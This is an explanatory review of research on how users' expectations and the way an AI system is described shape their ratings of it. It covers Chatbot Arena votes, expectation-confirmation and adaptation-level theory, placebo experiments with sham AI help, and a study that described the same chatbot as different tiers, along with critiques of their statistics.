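# How users' perceptions of an AI system change their judgement of its outputs

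## What can move a rating when the system has not changed

Developers, buyers and researchers use star ratings, votes between two answers, surveys and complaints to assess AI systems. These judgements also depend on the person making them. A user who has heard praise for a chatbot, or who has since tried a better one, may rate it differently even though the chatbot has not changed. When the difference comes from what the person believes about the system rather than what it does, it is an expectation effect, which is related to the placebo effect in medicine.

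In an experiment reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), people worked with the same large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some had read that it was the company's flagship, and others that it was an older, weaker version. Those given the flattering description rated the model higher. Researchers use the term "framing" for a description of a system that people receive before they use or rate it.

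Each of those ratings depends on four things. The system is the model and how its provider runs it, since even a model with fixed weights can answer differently after a change to its hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. The output is what a particular user gets, and it varies with what the user types. Perceived quality is how good the output seems to the user. The standard is how good it has to seem before the user will accept it. In the flagship case, both people used the same system, but their outputs may have differed because they typed different things. Perceived quality and the standard are in the user's mind, so logs don't record them.

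### A model of a single verdict

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) put perceived quality and the standard into a small formal model in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They designed the model for Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed LLMs side by side, and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

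Let *q_a* and *q_b* be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let *r* be the voter's acceptance threshold, the lowest quality that still counts as good enough. The voter turns both answers down if

max(*q_a*, *q_b*) < *r*

and otherwise prefers the answer with the higher *q*. (The equation leaves ties aside.)

Suppose a voter thinks answer A is worth 62 points out of 100 and answer B is worth 55. If the voter's threshold for a good enough answer is 50, both answers pass and the voter picks A. At 60, B fails, but the voter still picks A. At 65, both fail and the voter presses "both are bad". The vote has changed even though the answers are the same and the voter still thinks A is seven points better than B.

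The example involves two kinds of judgement. In an absolute verdict, the user compares an answer with a standard they have in mind. "Both are bad" is an absolute verdict, and so is a star rating, which uses a series of thresholds. In a relative verdict, the user picks the better of two answers seen together. A change in *r* can reverse the absolute verdict without changing how the answers rank. The Arena button records only one kind of verdict at a time. A vote that both answers are bad doesn't record which was better, and a vote for A shows that A was acceptable but not whether B was.

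It is tempting to conclude that rankings are immune to a moving standard. Chen and colleagues are careful not to, because the equation does not guarantee it. Here are four invented prompts put to the same two models:

| Prompt | *q_a* | *q_b* | Verdict when *r* = 50 | Verdict when *r* = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 55 | A is better | Both are bad |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | A is better | A is better |
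| 3 | 58 | 66 | B is better | B is better |
| 4 | 52 | 47 | A is better | Both are bad |

A wins three of four votes at the lower threshold but only one of the two that remain at the higher one, so its share of the decisive votes falls from 75% to 50% even though the voter hasn't changed their mind about any pair. The share holds steady only if A wins the same proportion of the comparisons that drop out as of those that stay. Chen and colleagues therefore base their prediction of a stable ranking on the psychology of comparison, which goes back to L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. Choosing between two things in view requires no remembered standard, so a drifting standard should have little effect on the choice. Their blind votes on unchanged models provide some evidence for testing this.

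Voters can reject an unchanged pair of models more often even if their threshold has not risen. They may read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers *q*. The prompts may be harder, the provider may have changed how it runs the models, or the website may have been redesigned. An average over many voters can also change because the people voting in August may not be the people who voted in May. Early buyers of a product tend to like it more than later ones do, so its average rating can fall just because later buyers start rating it.

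Raters' standards can loosen as well as tighten. Chen and colleagues cite research by Filippas, Horton and Golden on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose steeply without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

### How a belief gets into a rating

Telling users that a model is the flagship could directly change how good its answers seem. A reader may see a short paragraph as concise if they believe a leading model wrote it, and as lazy if they believe an outdated one did. This effect can be larger where quality is hard to check, as with a cover letter, than where an answer is either right or wrong, as with a sum. *Expectation confirmation theory*, Newcastle University's review of the satisfaction literature, notes that people who cannot easily evaluate how a complex technology performs may rely on what they expected of it.

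The same belief could also raise the standard users apply, so that praise for a system lowers its rating. People expect more of a flagship model, and an answer they would have accepted from a cheap model disappoints them when it comes from an expensive one.

In the verdict model, scrutiny works through perceived quality, but it can produce the same votes as a higher threshold. If the threshold stays at 60 and a closer reading lowers both answers to the first prompt by six points, to 56 and 49, the voter rejects both, just as when the threshold rose to 65. Chen and colleagues concede that votes alone do not distinguish the two effects, and they suggest using answers with known flaws to separate them. A closer reader should mark down the answers that contain errors but not the clean ones, whereas a reader with a higher standard should also reject clean answers that are merely adequate. It is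 not obvious whether a belief would increase or reduce scrutiny. Someone who trusts a flagship may skim its answers, or may test whether it deserves the name.

Ratings can also change because participants want to please the researcher. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues from which participants can infer what the researcher hopes to find, and participants may fit their answers to these cues. A participant who reads a page praising a chatbot, answers questions to prove that they read it, and then sees a scale running from "unintelligent" to "intelligent" can probably guess what the study is about. If they fit their rating to that guess, it rises even though their private opinion of the answer and their standard for it have not changed. This effect is difficult to rule out in any study whose participants read the description and know that they are being studied. It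 should matter less when the study measures something participants have a stake in, such as money wagered on the system's advice, and less still on a public website where there is no experimenter to please.

Finally, a belief about the system can change how people use it, which can change the output itself. In the flagship experiment, people who expected a strong model were more inclined to give it orders, while those who expected a weak one were more inclined to work alongside it. Morabito and colleagues found no difference in the quality of the finished work. If the quality had differed, the two groups' ratings could have differed too, even if every participant had judged the work accurately. Researchers can prevent this effect by having people rate saved answers that they had no part in producing, but they then can't study how people use the system.

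### Expectation-confirmation theory

Marketing researchers studied a version of this problem in consumer satisfaction. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), Richard Oliver proposed that satisfaction depends on what the consumer expected and on disconfirmation, the gap between that expectation and how the product turned out. He also proposed that satisfaction in turn affects the consumer's attitude and intention to buy. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of a flu inoculation, which included people who did and did not get the injection.

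Anol Bhattacherjee applied the idea to software. *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001) uses a survey of online banking users to examine why people keep using a system after they adopt it. In its model, users who have tried a system judge how far it confirmed their expectations. Confirmation raises both satisfaction and perceived usefulness, and perceived usefulness also raises satisfaction. Satisfaction and perceived usefulness together determine whether users intend to keep using the system. On this account, a complaint about an AI assistant partly reflects what the user expected.

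One known difficulty with the theory is that confirming a person's expectations is not enough to satisfy them. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, a reference page for information systems researchers, points out that a person who expects a poor product and gets one is unlikely to be pleased. Theorists have therefore proposed other standards of comparison, including desires, ideals and past experience with similar products. Another difficulty is that falling short of expectations lowers satisfaction more than exceeding them by the same amount raises it.

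Measurement is a more serious problem. Many studies, Bhattacherjee's included, ask people after use how far the system met their expectations. *Expectation confirmation* (Brown, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2008) explains that the answers mislead because current experience dominates them and because people like to be consistent, so they remember having expected roughly what they got. When expectation and experience closely agree, a researcher therefore cannot tell whether the expectation influenced the experience or the experience changed the memory of the expectation. Brown and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately, with expectations recorded before use. They also warn against simply subtracting one from the other, because a difference score assumes that expectation and experience have equal and opposite effects, which a study should test.

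### Adaptation-level theory

Expectation-confirmation studies usually take what a person expects of a particular system as the standard for judging it, whereas adaptation-level theory uses a broader standard based on everything of the same kind that the person has encountered. The American psychologist Harry Helson developed the theory and set it out at book length in 1964. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces how Helson's idea, which he first devised to explain colour vision, spread to the psychology of behaviour and then to economics.

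According to adaptation-level theory, people judge any stimulus against a neutral point, the adaptation level, which combines past and present stimulation. *Psychophysical research and map reading analysis*, a cartographer's account of the theory, lists four kinds of stimuli that contribute to this level: the focal stimulus a person is attending to, the contextual stimuli around it, anchoring stimuli used for comparison, and residual stimuli, which include remembered experience and emotional influences. For someone rating a chatbot, the focal stimulus is the answer on the screen, a second answer beside it is part of the context, and the residual stimuli include memories of other chatbots they have used.

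Suppose a user's level is the plain average of the answers they have seen. After answers worth 40, 50 and 60 points, the level is 50, and an answer worth 55 looks good. If two newer models then give the user answers worth 70 and 80, the level rises to 60, and the same 55-point answer looks poor. If products keep improving and the level keeps following them, satisfaction does not rise, a result that Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell named the hedonic treadmill in 1971. Because the level reflects a long history, one more strong answer should shift it only a little. Slow adaptation therefore differs from momentary contrast, in which a rater would turn harsh immediately after seeing something excellent and then recover.

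Laboratory work on perception supports the general idea well. *Context-dependent categorization* collects experiments in which people sort hues, distances, weights, time intervals or facial expressions into categories. The boundary between categories moves with the context, even when experimenters supply an explicit standard. Judging a hue is very different from judging an essay, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a written scoring guide will keep raters' standards fixed.

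The two theories predict different effects from blinding, which means hiding from the rater which system produced an answer. A rater who does not know which model they are judging has no expectations about that model to confirm or disappoint, so blinding can remove the effect of a name or reputation. It does not remove the rater's adaptation level, so ratings of an unchanged model can still fall as its competitors improve.

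### Assimilation and contrast

Praise given beforehand could move a rating in either direction. In assimilation the rating moves towards the expectation, so praise raises it. In contrast it moves away from the expectation, so that praise ends in disappointment and lowers it. Oliver's two ingredients allow for both. Write satisfaction in a simple linear form, with *E* for what a person expected and *P* for how the product performed:

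*S* = *aE* + *b*(*P* − *E*) = *bP* + (*a* − *b*)*E*

For a given performance, raising the expectation by one point changes satisfaction by *a* − *b*. Suppose performance is 6, and praise has led one user to expect 8 while criticism has led another to expect 4. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the first user's satisfaction is 4.0 and the second's is 3.2, so praise has helped. If the weights are swapped, satisfaction is 2.0 and 2.8, so praise has hurt. Praise can also have opposing effects in the verdict model, since it may raise both perceived quality and the threshold. The net effect depends on which it raises more.

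An experiment to decide between assimilation and contrast needs identical outputs and at least three groups: one that reads praise of the system, one that reads criticism and one that reads a neutral description. If assimilation occurs, the group that read praise should give the highest ratings and the group that read criticism the lowest. Contrast would reverse that order. Contrast therefore requires the praise group to finish below the neutral one. A fall in the praise group's ratings during use is not enough, because the group started high and may still finish above the others, in which case assimilation has weakened without reversing. Asking participants "how did it compare with what you expected?" tilts their answers towards contrast, because praise has raised their expectations, whereas asking "how good was it?" leaves both results possible.

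The assimilation-contrast model is a hybrid in which people's ratings move toward what they were promised when the gap between promise and performance is small, and away from it when the gap is large. Ratings should therefore rise as the praise gets stronger, then drop once the praise is no longer believable. A study that tests only one level of praise would measure a single point on that curve, so two such studies using different levels could report opposite effects and both be correct.

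Field evidence from ordinary workplace software leans towards the hybrid model, assimilation-contrast, though not all of it agrees. Brown and colleagues' 2008 paper followed the introduction of a new system in one organisation. Prior expectations about ease of use had no measurable effect on satisfaction, which experience explained best. For usefulness, experience was again the main influence, and its effect was slightly stronger among people who had expected more. But the study compared only three models: a contrast model, one in which any mismatch lowers satisfaction, and one with experience alone. It did not test assimilation. *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal, 2014) did, comparing six models using data from 1,113 people surveyed at two points in time. Assimilation-contrast best explained intention, use and satisfaction. *Expectation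 Confirmation in Technology Use*, which also draws on 1,113 people at two points in time, combines assimilation-contrast with prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, and argues that both are needed to explain the size and direction of the effects.

These field studies measured expectations that people already held. An employee who expects a lot from new software may also put more effort into learning it, get more out of it and rate it higher for that reason, which would look like assimilation in the data. To separate the effect of expectations from other differences between people, an experiment has to assign the expectations at random.

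## Experiments with AI help that does not exist

Researchers can assign expectations at random by telling some people that an AI is helping them and others that they are on their own. If the AI does not exist, it cannot have done anything to cause a difference between the groups. This is called a sham system, and it is the equivalent of a sugar pill in a drug trial.

Some early examples come from video games. In 2015 Alena Denisova and Paul Cairns told players that a game would adapt its difficulty to how well they played. The game did not adapt, but *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports that players who had been told this found it more immersive. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues reviewed such work before running their own sham experiments.

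In a typical study, the researchers describe the system to participants and back up the description with props such as a live webcam picture, electrodes or a fake loading screen. They check that participants understood the description and ask them how well they expect to do. Everyone then does the same task at the same difficulty and rates how it went. The researchers reveal the deception only at the end, and some also ask participants whether they had believed it. In some studies, each person works either with the supposed AI or without it. In others, each person does both, and half start with the supposed AI. This removes the effect of stable differences between people but makes the purpose of the study easier to guess.

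The reasoning holds only if the sham does nothing, which can be hard to arrange. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) found in *The Illusion of Control* that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One setting was a slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of posts in a Twitter feed, and the sham version shuffled the posts at random. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), a team that included Vaccaro, point out in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that a shuffled feed may be better than a chronological one because it turns up more varied posts. People might also enjoy clicking on things, or like having a control they never touch.

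Hsu and colleagues tested these explanations on 762 American adults, in an experiment designed so that it would give a different result under each explanation. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, as it would if expectations were responsible, but the effect was much smaller than in 2018. Participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may already have differed from the rest.

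### Word puzzles with an imaginary assistant

Kosch and colleagues ran two online experiments in which people rearranged letters to spell English words. In the first, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order, but the researchers described three supposed conditions to them and assigned each person to one. The conditions were no help, puzzles that got easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and puzzles that an AI picked to suit the stress and emotion it read from the webcam picture. The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255, after dropping those who had misunderstood the description, solved almost nothing or left the study unfinished.

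People who heard the mistake-based story expected to do better than the group without help, and they still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no reliable effect on either rating. This is surprising because the mistake-based rule was the one participants could check, since a run of wrong answers should have brought easier puzzles. Yet they reported that the puzzles had adapted to their performance. Kosch and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as an explanation. In a random sequence, an easy puzzle sometimes follows a mistake, and people may notice this more than the times when it doesn't.

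For the other experiment they recruited 100 new people and analysed data from 75. Each person did 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 with it off. This time the webcam story raised expectations, and participants expected to solve an average of 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved a little over 24 either way, so their forecast was about right with the AI and too low without it. Their ratings fell after they had done the puzzles, but by about the same amount in both conditions, so they still rated the AI condition higher. The belief therefore lasted through a session of about 40 minutes, but people spend much longer than that with a product they own.

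Neither experiment found a difference in accuracy between people with and without the supposed help. In the second, however, people who expected more from the AI tended to do better with it than without it, with a correlation of 0.28. Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for an effect on performance, but the support is weak because the experiment did not randomly assign how much people expected from the AI. Practice could produce the same pattern, since someone who does the AI round second may both expect to do better and actually do better because they have warmed up.

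### Telling people that the AI will make them worse

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a bad description of an AI system lowers users' expectations, as a good one can raise them, in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (presented at a conference in 2024). They told 31 people that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress, and 33 people that it had worsened performance, increased stress, and was unreliable and risky. Participants wore electrodes on one hand, which the AI would supposedly use to measure their stress and adjust the pace of the task. In each trial, a letter appeared for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, and the participant pressed a key to show which of two similar letters it had been, such as E or F. Everyone did 200 trials with the AI supposedly active and 200 with it inactive, but the pace was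 random throughout.

Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and afterwards both still thought they had. They did perform slightly better when the AI was supposedly on, responding in 604 milliseconds on average with 90.1% accuracy, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when it was off. The description they had read had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy.

To find out where the gain came from, Kloft and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options. The model treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The drift rate *ν* is the speed at which evidence builds up. The boundary separation *α* is how much evidence the person waits for, and the non-decision time *τ* covers seeing the letter and moving the finger. In the simplest version of the model,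 with one unit of noise and a starting point midway between the boundaries,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*αν*))

mean response time = *τ* + (*α* / 2*ν*) × tanh(*αν* / 2)

Some invented values show how the model separates caution (*α*) from the rate at which a person takes up evidence, called the drift rate (*ν*). With *α* = 1.1 and *ν* = 2, a person is right 90.0% of the time and takes 220 milliseconds to decide, not counting *τ*. If greater caution raises *α* to 1.15, accuracy rises to 90.9% but the decision takes 235 milliseconds. If *ν* rises to 2.1 instead, accuracy rises to 91.0% and the decision takes 215 milliseconds. More caution alone makes people slower, so a gain in both speed and accuracy points to a higher drift rate or less time spent outside the decision.

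Kloft and colleagues found that people had a higher drift rate and were slightly more cautious when they believed the AI was on. Participants' non-decision time was also shorter, mainly in the group that had read the negative description. Kloft and colleagues suggest that people may have felt more confident with the AI, since earlier research links confidence to drift rate.

They also argue that demand characteristics cannot explain the result, because people who had read that the AI would hurt their performance still improved. This rules out participants acting out the description, but participants could still have guessed that researchers who build an AI system and attach electrodes to people probably hope the system works, even though the description said otherwise.

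After learning of the deception, 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 said they had been somewhat suspicious and 10 said they had not believed in it at all. The gain in speed did not depend on their answers, although it should have been larger among believers if belief caused it. Some participants who said they had doubted the AI may have believed in it until they learned of the deception, which would hide such a difference.

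The finding that the bad description made little difference is also open to question. In the laboratory study, people who read it rated their expectations of the AI roughly half a point lower on a seven-point scale, a difference that narrowly failed the researchers' statistical test. An online follow-up with 90 people measured only expectations. Everyone read the bad description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This tested group expected less of the AI, averaging 4.6 on the seven-point scale compared with 5.1 for the others, though both averages were above the neutral 4. But when the researchers asked for a forecast of correct answers out of 200, the others expected about 20 more with the AI than without it, while the tested group expected about 3 more, which is not distinguishable from zero.

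Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that "we can't make them AI doomers simply by telling them a program doesn't work". The follow-up supports this, since even careful readers did not expect the AI to harm them, but it also suggests that some of the optimism came from people who hadn't taken in the warning. Negative descriptions can lower people's performance with other technology. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Halbhuber and colleagues in which game players performed worse when a description led them to expect a slow connection.

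### Taking risks with an imaginary brain implant's cousin

In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted 30 people with a brain–computer interface in the form of a cap of electrodes. They told participants that an AI would read their brain activity and play inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. The cap recorded brain activity but played no sounds. Participants then played a card game for points, once with the sounds supposedly on and once with them off, believing that their pay depended on the score. In each round, they briefly saw all the cards before the computer shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow. They then turned over cards one at a time, gaining a few points for most cards and losing hundreds if they hit a loss card.

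The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the sounds and 347 without, but on average they did not turn over reliably more cards when they thought the sounds were on. Only those who expected a larger benefit took more risks with the supposed help. The paper's subtitle, which states that anticipating augmentation increases risk-taking, is a stronger claim than this result supports. The researchers assigned the description at random, but not how much each person expected from it.

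The evidence that participants still believed in the device after the game is also weaker than it looks. Villa and colleagues tested the answers against a neutral value of 3, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The average answer to whether the augmentation had improved performance was 4.1.

### Why the studies disagree about performance

In the newest of these experiments, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 people click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers described it as a plain mouse in one round, as a mouse with AI that corrected jerky movements in another, and as a mouse with AI guided by a sensor under the other hand in a third. Expectations rose from 3.6 out of 7 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 with either AI description, but speed and accuracy barely changed.

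| Study | People analysed | Task | Trials per condition | Performance with the sham, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, separate groups | 255 | Word puzzles | 20 | 0.5 points more accurate (mistake-based story); 3.0 points less accurate (webcam story) |
| Kosch and colleagues, same people twice | 75 | Word puzzles | 40 | 0.4 points more accurate |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | Telling letters apart | 200 | 0.7 points more accurate; 7 milliseconds faster |
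| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | Clicking on targets | 225 | About 1% better or less on a combined measure of speed and accuracy |

Only Kloft and colleagues report a reliable difference, but the gain in speed they found is also only about 1%. The studies' results differ less in the size of the effect than in whether it is statistically distinguishable from zero, which depends on how precisely each study could measure it.

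Kosch and colleagues planned their second experiment to detect a difference of about three percentage points, assuming that the gap between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their reported test result implies a standard deviation nearer 25. With 75 people, their data are compatible with a true difference of five points in either direction, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the letter task.

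The positive result also has a weakness. The gain in speed was 0.12 standard deviations, measured on each person's average. A study in which each person does both conditions needs roughly (2.8 / *d*)² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. That is about 540 people for this effect, and Kloft and colleagues had 58. They found the effect by analysing more than 22,000 single responses with a model that, as they describe it, lets average speed vary between people but assumes that the sham changed everyone's speed by the same amount. If people react differently to a sham, this assumption makes the result look more certain than it is.

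The tasks may matter as well. Being more alert should help someone identify a letter shown for a twentieth of a second, but it may not help them find a word that doesn't come to mind. Alertness should also help with clicking on targets, but 28 people are too few to show whether it did. Even if the gain in the letter task is real, it is small compared with the effect of practice, which made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

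The sham changes people's expectations before use more consistently than their ratings afterwards. All four teams used the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and none found that the sham changed the answers. Von Felten and colleagues also found no reliable change in usability scores, although in interviews participants called the mouse with supposed movement correction "smoother" and "faster". Lasting effects appear mainly when researchers ask about the supposed help or how well people did with it. These questions remind participants of the description, so demand characteristics may account for some of the answers.

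The mouse with the hand sensor had the lowest usability score, 73 out of 100 compared with 83 for the plain mouse, although people expected the most from it. Disappointment after high expectations could explain the low score, but the difference was not significant in the more robust statistical test. The sham sensor may also have made the mouse harder to use, as one participant complained of having to concentrate on the hand resting on it.

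### From sham help to real help

A sham experiment measures the effect of believing you have AI help when you have none. Belief may have a different effect when the help is real, and that is the effect a company selling a working assistant needs to know. Suppose people rate their work at 50 points when they work alone and at 56 with a sham assistant, so belief adds six points. A real assistant might raise the rating to 70 when people don't know it is there and to 72 when they do. Belief would then add only two points, perhaps because the help is obvious without any description. It could also add more than six, if people who believe in a real assistant rely on it more and so get more out of it.

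To find out, researchers would have to vary both the description and the help. Von Felten and colleagues left out a working AI mouse because each person tried every version, and experiencing real help could have affected the later rounds. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Spiel and colleagues that partly fills this gap. Everyone played a version of Tetris that really did adjust its speed to the player, but only some knew it did. The blocks fell at different speeds in the two groups, which suggests that knowing about the system changed how people played and therefore what the system did.

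Most of these studies are early. Kosch and colleagues published theirs before ChatGPT came out, and none of the four teams tested a language model. The mouse experiment shows that an AI label can still raise expectations in 2026, at least among students, nearly all of them from technical fields. But the label does not always help. In a 2025 study of AI-powered game dialogue by Sridharan and colleagues, cited by von Felten and colleagues, players rated the story more highly when they believed a person had written it.

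A sham chatbot is hard to make because it has to reply, and its replies may be useful. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) applies the placebo idea to people choosing between AI models, and predicts that those who pick a model with lower advertised performance will be less satisfied and rate its quality lower. Both models in such a comparison give real answers, so to attribute a difference in ratings to belief, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only its description.

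## Experiments that describe the same chatbot in different ways

Morabito and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with language models that gave real answers. They took three models from the GPT family and three from the Claude family, and used public benchmark rankings to sort each family into a top, a middle and a bottom tier. Each participant worked with one of the six models after viewing a landing page that described it as top, middle or bottom tier. The experiment paired every real tier with every described tier, so a third of the participants saw their model's real tier, a third saw a higher one, and a third saw a lower one.

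The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and assigned nine to each of the 18 combinations of model and description. Participants answered three questions to show that they had understood the page, then did three tasks with the chatbot. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote to an office furniture dealer to ask for a sales job, and turned strings of letters such as CRTW into funny acronyms. The best entry in each task won $10.

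### Ratings before use

Participants filled in the same two questionnaires about the model before and after the tasks. One covers mainly usefulness and ease of use, and the other perceived intelligence, using pairs of words such as "foolish" and "sensible". The average scores before the tasks were as follows.

| Landing page | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) |
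|---|---|---|
| Oversold the model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Described it accurately | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold it | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold group rated the model 0.43 standard deviations higher than the undersold group did for usefulness (p = 0.029) and 0.66 higher for intelligence (p = 0.0009). Most of the gap in intelligence ratings comes from the weak descriptions. The undersold group rated the model's intelligence 0.53 standard deviations lower than the accurate group did, while the oversold group rated it only 0.12 higher, a difference not distinguishable from zero.

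Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. With six comparisons (three pairs of groups on two questionnaires), the simplest correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. Both intelligence results meet that threshold (the weak description against the accurate one had p = 0.007), but the usefulness result does not. They argue that finding the same pattern on two questionnaires protects against false positives. It offers some protection, but the same people filled in both questionnaires in one sitting, so a chance difference between the groups could easily appear on both.

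Morabito and colleagues also describe their procedure inconsistently. They write that participants completed the first questionnaires before seeing the landing page, yet they analyse the answers as reactions to it. If participants had not yet seen the page, it could not have affected their answers, and random assignment alone would rarely produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence. A mistake in describing the order is more likely, but the result depends on participants having seen the page first.

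The description did not have a measurably smaller effect on people who often used chatbots or felt comfortable with AI, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

### Whether the description still mattered after use

After the tasks, ratings had risen in the undersold group, fallen in the oversold group, and fallen slightly in the accurate group. Morabito and colleagues report that the description still influenced people's impressions after use. As evidence, they show that the further a description fell below the real tier, the more a person's rating rose, even with the real tier held constant.

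This shows that the description affected how much ratings changed, but not that it affected the final ratings. Suppose the oversold group starts at 5.5 and the undersold group at 4.8. If both finish at 5.2, the description no longer affects ratings, even though one group has fallen by 0.3 points and the other has risen by 0.4. One group would also fall and the other rise if they moved closer together without meeting. Only the final ratings can distinguish these two cases, and the researchers' main tests concern the ratings before use and the change during it.

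Even the final ratings of the three groups would be hard to compare, because the groups used different models. The researchers could not oversell a top-tier model, since there was no higher tier to call it, so two thirds of the oversold group had a bottom-tier model and the rest a middle one. Two thirds of the undersold group had a top-tier model. Part of the oversold group's disappointment may therefore have been a fair response to a weaker chatbot. The fairest test would compare the final ratings of people who used the same model after reading different pages, but with only nine people for each combination of model and page, that comparison would be imprecise unless the researchers pooled results across models.

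The same imbalance affects the findings about behaviour. On the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them, while undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and worked more collaboratively. Morabito and colleagues suggest that oversold users kept prompting for something the model was failing to deliver. That may be so, but people using a weaker model may need more attempts whatever they have read about it. The pattern was weaker or inconsistent on the other two tasks. The acronym task always came last, so the researchers cannot tell whether the description mattered more there because the task was open-ended or because the description's effect had built up during the session.

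The experiment took place in one session. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a month has many more chances to correct a first impression, and may also hear more about its reputation.

### Whether the description changed the work

GPT-5 scored each finished piece of work from 1 to 5 without access to the description the participant had read. Each step up in the model's real tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.276). Morabito and colleagues conclude that the description did not affect the quality of the work.

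The data are less conclusive than that. A coefficient of 0.14 with that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.38, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as the measured effect of a better model. The interval is wide partly because overselling goes with weaker models in this design (the correlation is −0.67), which makes it hard for a regression to separate the effects of overselling and model quality.

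The scores were also noisy. Three people rated a sample of the work for each task, and the average correlation between their ratings was only 0.30. GPT-5's scores also correlated with the human ratings at 0.30 overall, but the correlation was 0.48 for work done with Claude models and 0.18 for work done with GPT models. On the picture task, the scores did not differ reliably even between the real model tiers (p = 0.52), so finding no effect of the description on that task is weak evidence that there was none.

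Low agreement is understandable when the question is how funny an acronym is, but it makes the study better evidence that descriptions change opinions than that they leave the work unchanged.

### What went along with a change of opinion

Morabito and colleagues then asked why some people's opinion of the model rose during the session and others' fell. The quality of a person's work had almost no relation to the change, with a correlation of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence. Two other measures had much stronger correlations:

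| Measure | Correlation with change in usefulness rating | Correlation with change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at doing the task with the chatbot | 0.47 | 0.36 |

From this they conclude that users rate their experience of the interaction rather than its output. But the question "did the model meet your expectations?" is very close to the change in opinion it is supposed to explain. A person's change score compares their opinions before and after use, and they make much the same comparison in their head when they answer the expectations question. The researchers reply that the questions used different scales, came at different times and covered different things. Those differences rule out simple duplication, but someone who ends up liking the chatbot will still tend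 to give favourable answers to both.

They describe the confidence measure as fully independent because it concerns the user's ability rather than the model's. Its wording makes that doubtful. Participants rated statements such as "I believe I succeeded at the message writing task using the chatbot", and a person can agree with that statement because the chatbot did well.

The landing pages also affected answers to the expectations question too little to support the argument. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (fell short) to 3 (exceeded), and the groups differed reliably only on the acronym task, where the undersold group averaged 2.37 and the oversold group 2.06. On the job message, the averages were 2.26 and 2.30. If people had judged the chatbot against the landing page's promises, undersold users should have been more pleasantly surprised than oversold users on every task, particularly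 since most undersold users had a top-tier model.

The weak correlation between quality and opinion may also come from noisy scoring. If GPT-5's scores correlate at 0.55 with true quality, a real correlation of 0.20 between quality and opinion will appear as 0.11. The final piece of work is also only part of what a chatbot does for its user. A model that needs ten attempts to produce a good acronym gives worse service than one that needs two, even if the acronyms are equally funny.

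### From one named model to public leaderboards

Morabito and colleagues extend their findings to the preference data behind public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which they say "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their experiment does not support this, because its participants believed they knew which model they were using, whereas Arena visitors vote on two answers without seeing the models' names. A landing page, a tier name or a company's reputation cannot sway the vote towards one answer if the voter does not know which model wrote it.

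Participants in the experiment also judged the chatbot on its own, whereas Arena voters mostly compare models' answers, so their votes should depend less on what they expect of AI in general. A model's reputation could still affect votes if voters recognise its style, but the experiment did not examine this.

To support the phrase "at least as much", the researchers would also have to compare the description's effect on people's final ratings with the real tier's effect on those ratings. They do make such a comparison for the quality of the work, and there the real tier had the larger effect.

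The findings are more relevant where users know which system they are using, as with app store ratings, workplace satisfaction surveys and the thumbs-up button inside a named chatbot. If a company switches its staff from a model it called "advanced" to one it calls "lite", satisfaction may fall even if the answers are just as good. The company could adjust for this by asking staff what they expect before they start using the new model, but it would have to plan the survey before announcing the change.

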